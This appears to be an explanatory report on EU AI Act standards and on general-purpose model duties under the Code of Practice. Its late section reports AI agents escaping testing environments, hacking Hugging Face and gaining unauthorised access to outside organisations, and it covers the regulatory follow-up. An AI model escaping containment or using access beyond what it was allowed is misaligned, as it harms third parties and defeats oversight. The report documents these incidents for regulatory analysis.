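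That October, the organisations' technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. Under these measures, a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. Work had sped up significantly by February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). But by early December the Commission had cited only one standard, and lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

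The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027. By definition, a standards organisation adopts a harmonised standard on the basis of a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the 2025 request if any standards are still unfinished then.

### What makes AI hard to standardise

A product standard normally describes a test that any competent laboratory can repeat with the same result, such as pulling a toy's wheel with a set force. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why repeatable tests are difficult for AI. A model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the random settings, hardware and software versions, but the test conditions then differ from real use.

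Bisconti and Galisai propose checking whether measured properties stay stable instead of requiring identical outputs. A laboratory would first test the system under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results changed. For example, software that ranks job applicants could produce a different list each time, but the share of qualified applicants it shortlists would have to stay within a stated range.

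Training data cause a different problem, because a system's behaviour depends on data that providers often get from third parties or from open datasets with incomplete documentation. A standard would miss a main source of failure if it ignored data, but requiring complete control over all data would block legitimate products. Bisconti and Galisai recommend requiring more control and evidence as the possible harm increases.

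The tests are also immature. Models can score well on many benchmarks by recognising superficial patterns, and their performance can fall sharply when the test data change slightly. Bias depends on the setting, so a single score cannot capture it. Providers update their models often, so one test at launch is not enough, but repeating every test after each update may cost too much.

Even a reliable test does not determine how good a result must be. An error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai therefore argue that general standards can specify how to measure errors, but separate standards for each sector would have to set the limits. The Commission's request covers AI in general and mostly leaves sector-specific rules optional. The Commission asks for accuracy metrics and levels specific to certain systems only "where justified".

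If a standard specifies only methods, a presumption of conformity based on it will indicate that the provider measured and justified its error rate properly, but not that the rate is low.

The standards must also pass a review designed for more conventional products. The Commission uses a checklist to verify that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests are reproducible, and that its requirements concern the product and not the manufacturer's competence or resources. The last criterion is hard to apply to the AI Act, because Article 17 requires the provider to have adequate procedures and resources.

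In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked all the drafts against this list. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission reported problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

### Fairness has no agreed threshold

The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but engineers have no accepted unit for measuring harm to a right. Measures of discrimination, for example, can disagree. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Software that shortlists all the qualified applicants and no one else selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Its error rate is zero for both sexes, but its selection rate is higher for men.

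Suppose the employer wants 50 people of each sex on the shortlist. Even the best possible software would have to reject 10 qualified men and include 10 unqualified women. This makes the selection rates equal but leaves the error rates unequal. No software can make both equal here unless it also makes mistakes about both groups. The employer's idea of "qualified" may also be biased, for instance if it reflects past promotions in a company that favoured men.

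A standard could prescribe one of these measures, set a maximum gap, or let the provider choose a measure and explain the choice. In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, Napolitano (2026) writes that the draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, will help determine what counts as fair under Article 10. She thinks companies still have too much power over this question. The standards organisations opened the draft for public comment in October 2026.

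She points to Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the algorithm discriminated by sex, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Neither body needed a technical standard to find discrimination. But equality regulators never examine most systems, so the standard's definition of fairness may be the only one that engineers test against.

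### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286 covers the quality management systems that Article 17 requires. The draft went to public enquiry in October 2025, and the standards bodies' final vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert dates adoption to 12 July, possibly because ratification follows the vote. On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, the first such citation under the AI Act.

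Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* that EN 18286 defines quality as meeting legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. By contrast, a company following ISO 9001, the best-known international quality management standard, aims to satisfy the requirements of its customers and other interested parties. Software that cuts 1,000 job applications to 20 may satisfy an employer, but it does not meet EN 18286's definition of quality if it discriminates.

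The October 2025 draft, a sample of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also defines a complaint broadly, as any statement that an AI system breaks the rules or causes harm. People who are not customers, such as rejected job applicants, can therefore make one.

One part of the standard covers the company as a whole. Managers must set a quality policy, assign responsibilities, provide competent staff and review whether the procedures work. The other part covers each AI system from first design to retirement. A provider of recruitment software, for example, must identify the legal requirements, turn them into design requirements, test the software against them and keep the evidence. After release, it must monitor the software, handle complaints and report serious incidents.

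The table matches the main subjects of Article 17 and the technical documentation required by Article 11 to the clause headings of the October 2025 draft.

| Subject in the Act | Clause in the draft |
|---|---|
| Strategy for compliance | 4.4 |
| Records | 4.5 |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | 5.1 and 5.3 |
| Resources and suppliers | 7.1 and 9.2 |
| Communication, including with authorities | 7.3 |
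| Risk management | 8.1, alongside a separate standard |
| Design and development | 8.3 |
| Testing and validation | 8.4 |
| Data management | 8.5 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | 8.7 |
| Monitoring after release | 9.4 |
| Serious incidents | 9.5 |

Naderi and colleagues point out that EN 18286 is not itself a risk management system or a procedure for assessing a product. It requires a recruitment software company, for example, to have a testing procedure, but does not set a limit on the acceptable gap between men and women. The draft's procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights are in an informative annex, which guides providers but does not bind them.

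Most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems, and deployers have no conformity assessment to complete. Naderi and colleagues, who work for BSI, the British standards body, wrongly tell companies on one slide that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need an outside conformity assessment. BSI sells certification. A company can buy a certificate for EN 18286, but it does not replace a legally required outside assessment unless a notified body has also carried out the procedure in Annex VII.

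### What Annex ZA can claim

A clause with the right heading can create a presumption only if Annex ZA matches it with a legal requirement. The 2025 request requires the annex to list any relevant requirement that the standard omits or covers only in part. Under the same request, a clause that merely refers to another standard does not count as covering the legal requirement that the other standard addresses.

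These rules matter most for risk management. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include the Article 9 risk management system. EN 18286 can cover the duty to have such a system and connect it to the provider's other procedures, but it cannot cover Article 9 by referring to the future risk management standard. A provider that follows only EN 18286 must therefore prove by other means that it has identified and reduced the risks properly.

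The Commission told the drafters to cover Article 11, on technical documentation, fully in other standards, particularly the one on quality management, instead of requesting a separate standard for it. Any presumption of conformity with Article 11 covers only the parts of the article that Annex ZA matches to the documentation clause.

### The gap in Article 40

Article 40(1) does not mention Section 3, which contains Article 17, so on a literal reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its quality management system complies.

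In the preamble to its request, the Commission describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15. But it also requested standards on Articles 17 and 43, to which, by that description, the presumption does not apply.

There are good arguments for reading the presumption as covering Article 17. Citing EN 18286 would achieve little if it had no effect on that article. The European Parliament's research service describes the presumption as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations", without excluding Article 17. CEN-CENELEC more cautiously promises companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity" with the article.

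The literal reading fits the wording of Article 40(1) better, but the practical difference may be small. An authority that rejected a quality management system built to EN 18286 would have to explain why a standard the Commission requested, reviewed and cited for this purpose was inadequate. The choice of reading would matter mainly in close cases, because a presumption puts the burden of proof on the authority. The Court of Justice or a further amendment would have to settle the question.

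### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

Many companies already follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. The Commission has not cited it, so it creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission also judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. If recruitment software rejects disabled applicants and nobody notices, the commercial risk to the provider may seem small, but the harm to the applicants is serious.

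ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs AI, while EN 18286 covers whether each system in a defined group meets the Act. Naderi and colleagues find considerable overlap in management responsibilities, planning, documents and reviews. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company select many of its controls, and it has no equivalent of the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of that work but has to add procedures for individual systems.

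Bisconti and Galisai would like European standards to adopt international clauses where possible, so that companies don't have to follow two sets of rules. The Commission's request allows this only if the international text is compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions.

### The standards still to come

Naderi and colleagues list five other drafts, and the bias standard makes a sixth. A further document on conformity assessment is also in preparation.

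| Subject | Draft | Article | What the Commission asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | A continuous process throughout the system's life |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | Rules on data quality and governance |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | No separate request; supports the work on data |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 | Detailed specifications for each of the three |
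| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Ways to choose, declare and measure accuracy, and specifications for robustness |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Specifications that take account of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Conformity assessment | In preparation | 43 | Procedures for self-assessment and outside assessment |

All of these were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The bias draft is very unlikely to meet the organisations' end-of-year target, because its public enquiry would normally end around the turn of the year and the experts must then deal with the comments.

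EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the bias standard in October 2027, less than two months before the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. The presumption would then be available before the rules apply, but a company could hardly redesign its tests, retrain a model and complete its assessment in that time. It can start earlier by using the draft, but the final text may differ.

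The document on conformity assessment may never carry a presumption. The Commission asked for harmonised standards on the other nine subjects, with supporting documents if necessary, but for this one it accepted either a harmonised standard or a supporting document. Article 43, which governs conformity assessment, is also in a later section of the Act than the requirements named in Article 40(1). The document could still help assessors work consistently.

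### When the Commission can write the rules itself

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, its own technical rules, if two conditions are met. First, the request for standards must have failed, because the standards organisations refused it, missed the deadline, or produced standards that do not match the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must neither have cited a standard covering the requirements in question nor expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

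The missed deadlines satisfy the first condition. The second is less clear, because work on the standards is progressing and "reasonable period" has no fixed length. In December 2026, the Commission could argue that it expects the standards before the rules apply. A biometrics company preparing for a release in early 2028 could reply that that would be too late.

Common specifications create the same presumption as a cited standard, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. For high-risk systems, the Commission's power to adopt common specifications covers only the requirements in Section 2, as Article 40(1) does, so the Commission could not have used it to replace EN 18286.

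In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, because it valued the technical knowledge and consensus that standardisation brings. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and in the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help companies understand the law, but it would not let a biometrics provider avoid a notified body.

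### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write the text or vote. The Commission says this helps it find faults early enough to prevent a rejection at the end.

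Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the standards work. The Commission cites a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance, since the survey counts experts without measuring their influence. Outsiders also cannot check who the "independents" are, because the experts' affiliations are not public, and a consultant with technology companies as clients might describe himself as independent.

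Still, other interests have a real role. A representative of small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness. The EU helps pay for this with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to the trade unions, which cover all their standards work, not only AI. These organisations still struggle with the cost of long projects, according to the Commission's own evaluation.

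The Commission also defends industry's part in the work, arguing that companies have much of the technical knowledge needed to write the standards and are their main users. Both points are reasonable for a test of robustness but less persuasive for a standard on fairness, where the people the software is used to judge have as much at stake as those who build it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It argued mainly that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott*, so the public should be able to see who writes them.

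The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the Court's 2024 ruling on free access to standards did not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that it had to refuse access because releasing such papers would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. It also said that it did not receive minutes directly or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials from the AI Office unit can open the committee's folders on the standards organisations' online platform, so the difference between having access to minutes and holding them is small.

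The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude employees of AI providers. This is a good objection to copying the rules in full, but not to publishing affiliations, because a committee can include a company's engineers and still disclose who employs them.

In their reply, attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should not leave the bodies involved. They also stressed that anyone can comment during a public enquiry, and that they had done more than usual to inform people about AI standards. Their examples included a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Readers can learn from these how the work is going, but not which expert argued for a particular clause.

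The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally demand more openness from the standards organisations.

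In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

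The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, but it has some leverage over the standards organisations because it helps fund them, writes the requests and decides which standards to cite. If it has to replace the current request in February 2027, it could require stricter reporting on who takes part while most drafts are still open to change.

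## 2023 to 2026: what frontier models must do before release

None of the AI standards now in preparation covers general-purpose models, because the Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems. The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, Chapter V, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The European Parliament's research service lists the chapter among the changes that Parliament and the Council made during the negotiations.

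OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the Council agreed on its position. The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems later. In June 2023, Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", including testing with help from independent experts. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers. The December 2023 compromise gave every provider of a general-purpose model a few duties and providers of the most advanced models several more, and left the detail to codes of practice.

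The Act does not require a conformity assessment for general-purpose models, so they need no declaration of conformity, CE marking or review by a notified body. The procedure would have fitted them badly, because it judges a system, such as recruitment software, against its intended purpose, and a language model has no single purpose. Its provider cannot show that it is accurate enough for hiring before somebody has built a hiring tool with it.

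### Counting the training computation

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Unlike a presumption of conformity, this presumption works against the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users.

Engineers estimate training computation from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

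*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Take an illustrative company that plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

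*C* ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The model will exceed the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training. The company can check the estimate against its hardware. If it uses 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy on average, it performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. At that rate training takes about 52 days.

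A smaller model can also exceed the threshold, because under the Act's recitals the computation used to generate artificial training data counts too. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If a model with 400 billion parameters generated 5 trillion of the training tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, generating them adds 4 × 10^24. The total is then 1.03 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.

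Computation is easy to measure in advance but a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, while cheaper hardware brings ordinary models over the threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter raised the second problem in a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They called on the Commission to raise the threshold, add criteria based on capabilities or make the presumption easier to contest.

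The company needs to reserve computing power long before training starts. It will normally know by that point that its model will exceed the threshold, so its two weeks to notify the Commission start before training does. The AI Office can therefore learn of a frontier model months before release.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | All providers of general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request |
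| 53(1)(b) | All | Give companies that build on the model the information they need |
| 53(1)(c) | All | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| 53(1)(d) | All | Publish a summary of the training content |
| 55(1)(a) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| 55(1)(b) | Same | Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level |
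| 55(1)(c) | Same | Track and report serious incidents |
| 55(1)(d) | Same | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack |

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they have systemic risk. Providers from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

The systemic risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Article 55 does not set a limit for any of them. For example, it does not specify how much help with a biological weapon would make a model too dangerous to release.

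Of the eight duties, only the summary of training content requires a public document, so it is the easiest for outsiders to check. Five days after enforcement began, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought that about 20 more models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

### From framework to release under the Code of Practice

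The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its safety and security chapter covers Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a framework, the provider's general plan for managing systemic risk. In it, the provider must describe when it will test models during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as models become more capable. The provider must also forecast when one of its models will reach a level of risk that none of them has reached before.

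The framework has deadlines before release. The dates below assume that the illustrative company is new to these rules, signs the Code and uses all the time available.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company commits to the training run and knows that it will exceed 10^25 operations |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 15 March | Last day to adopt the framework, four weeks after notification |
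| 22 March | Last day to give the AI Office the unredacted framework |
| 1 September | Release, by which time the AI Office must have the Model Report |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report if the AI Office accepts a delay |

A provider must also have adopted its framework at least two weeks before release, which matters if it notifies late. The AI Office can object during this time, but the Code does not require the provider to wait for a reply.

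Next, the company identifies the risks. It must consider four for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, using past incidents and information about similar models, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

The company then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as from experts or incident databases, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. These can include question sets, simulated attacks and trials that measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about. The company uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as a number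 or in a word such as "moderate".

The company compares the results with acceptance criteria that it wrote itself. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because its testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability and users may later find ways around its safeguards. For example, if the company sets a dangerous tier for biological weapons at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, it can't conclude from a score of 55% alone that the model is safe.

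If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed. It has to add safeguards, such as filtering dangerous answers or limiting access to vetted users, and repeat the assessment. It must also protect the model from theft, including by its own staff, until it deletes the model or publishes the parameters.

This does restrict release, but the company applies the restriction to itself. It chooses the test, the 60% line and the margin, much as a provider of recruitment software chooses its own thresholds under Article 9. The AI Office can measure those choices against the requirement to use state-of-the-art methods. That requirement is less help in deciding how much risk is acceptable, for which there is no agreed scientific method.

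### What outside evaluators can do

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one or the company has searched in good time and found nobody qualified. The company must justify any exception to the AI Office.

The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could also reward a half-hearted search. Its effect depends largely on who counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office held a workshop on this question and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

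An outside evaluator has less power than a notified body because it issues no certificate and the company may release the model against the evaluator's advice. But the company has to tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's findings influenced its decision, and attach any available report, subject to confidentiality. Releasing the model despite a warning would therefore leave a record that the AI Office could use later.

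After release, the company must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The second lets them see what the model would do if somebody disabled its protections. Under the terms that Samwald and colleagues set out, the company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of a vulnerability for more than 30 business days.

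### The Model Report

The company records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model and how the company expects people to use it, and explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that the AI Office can check more than a summary score. For example, the samples might show that a model failed a hacking test because the testers gave it faulty tools.

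The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. Neither the Code nor Chapter V requires the AI Office to approve the report or agree to the release. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, the company must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risks.

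A company that sends its report on the morning of the release therefore complies with the Code, even though the AI Office has no time to read the report before the model is released. Regular contact during development could partly compensate, since the AI Office will already have the company's notification and framework. The Code also requires companies to update their reports when the risks change.

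Outsiders see much less than the AI Office, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework and report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. No provider appears to have published a complete Model Report by December 2026. Several publish "system cards" when they release a model. These contain some of the same information, but they don't show what the AI Office received or how it reacted.

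### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's page on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code. According to TechInformed, the company complained that the Code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path", while xAI called the parts it rejected "overreach". The list of signatories includes no Chinese developers either.

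The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code states that a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means. Like Google, Meta must evaluate any model with systemic risk, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model. But Meta must also persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that providers outside the Code compare their methods with it and explain the gaps. They also warn that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

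### Relying on a code without a presumption

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This confirmation resembles the citation of a harmonised standard but has a weaker legal effect.

Under Article 40(1), a general-purpose model that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the Chapter V duties that the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, Article 53(4) lets a provider "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and Article 55(2) repeats the rule for models with systemic risk. Under both articles, following the code is an accepted way to show compliance but does not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

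In 2026, lawmakers made clear in Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They therefore withdrew the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. The recital still says that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate. It cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) for this, but the second is probably an error for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns the representatives of foreign providers.

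Only a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards confirms. Suppose the AI Office thinks the illustrative company tested its model too superficially for biological risks. If the company had followed a cited standard on such tests, the Office would have to prove that the company had applied the standard wrongly or had breached Article 55 itself. If the company has followed only the Code, it can explain why its tests meet the Code, but the Office does not have to presume that they meet the Act. According to the Code's first page, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

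The gap may be narrower in practice. If the Commission had declared a code adequate, it would find it awkward to fine a company for doing exactly what that code required, and a court would expect an explanation. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. But the Code relies so heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" that the Commission and the company will often disagree about whether the company followed it. A standard with a repeatable test would give a company more protection than the Code, even without the presumption of conformity.

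The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission cannot easily adopt common specifications instead, because Article 41 allows these only after a request for standards has failed. So no provider of a frontier model can currently obtain a presumption of conformity with Chapter V.

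### The AI Office's powers

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Test the model itself or through experts it appoints (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Require the provider to comply with its duties (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate |
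| Require measures against a systemic risk (Article 93) | If its own tests have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | For an intentional or negligent breach, including misleading answers or refused access; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

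According to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. A Scientific Panel of independent experts, appointed in June 2026, can alert the Office to systemic risks.

None of these steps puts a model's release on hold. To prevent a release, the AI Office would have to know about a problem, gather enough evidence and act in time, all with limited staff. The experts behind the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act altogether. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the AI Office is short of staff,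 models still come out on schedule but with less scrutiny, whereas a short-staffed medicines agency delays new drugs because companies have to wait for its approval.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office needed its enforcement powers almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies.

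On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The requests also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

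OpenAI and Anthropic then received more specific requests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Scientific Panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. The companies had to explain every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

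The AI Office is therefore investigating both whether the paperwork exists and whether the companies' safeguards work. But it asked its questions after the models had escaped. Access to models has also been slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months. Anthropic may have granted that access voluntarily, without the Commission using its legal power to test models. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, restriction or recall under these rules.

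### Models used only inside the company

The incidents also exposed a dispute about the Act's scope. The question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

Lawyers who think Chapter V of the AI Act does not cover unreleased models start from the Act's definitions. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), sets out the argument. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market. These definitions suggest that an unreleased prototype is not yet a general-purpose model, that its developer is not yet its provider, and that Chapter V does not yet apply. Article 2 separately excludes research, testing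 and development before release from the whole Act.

Two provisions count against the narrow reading that Chapter V has no effect until a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify can begin before training ends, which would make little sense on the narrow reading. A defender of that reading can answer that a company planning to release a model must prepare for its duties, but that this does not bring every experiment under the Act.

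A narrower reply depends on whether the escaped model was a new version of one already on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later versions as part of the same model if they come from the same large training run. Such a version would then be part of a model on the market, even if the company was still testing it. This could cover many incidents at companies that update their models constantly, but not one involving an entirely new model.

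A company might also use an unreleased model internally for more than research, for example to write the code for its public chatbot or to monitor its other models for months. The Commission treats some models used in these ways as already on the market. The recital it relies on concerns models that a company uses in its own processes, so it does not clearly cover a model that is only being tested. An accidental attack on another firm also does not easily count as "testing in real world conditions", which the Act covers under Article 2, because the company never planned to run a test there.

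OpenAI and Anthropic face a further difficulty because both signed the Code. It requires signatories to have a framework that takes account of the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and must send an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This suggests the company did not treat the incident as plainly outside the law, though it could have reported as a precaution. A voluntary code cannot extend the scope of a regulation, so breaking these promises would not by itself justify a fine.

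The narrow reading is the more natural one for a new prototype that a company has only tested. It is much weaker for a new version of a released model, or for a model that already does the company's everyday work. The AI Office can pursue its questions without deciding whether the narrow reading is correct, because OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of other models and must show that their security protects those models. The Office would have to decide before fining either company for the escape itself, and a fined company could challenge the Office's reading in the Court of Justice.

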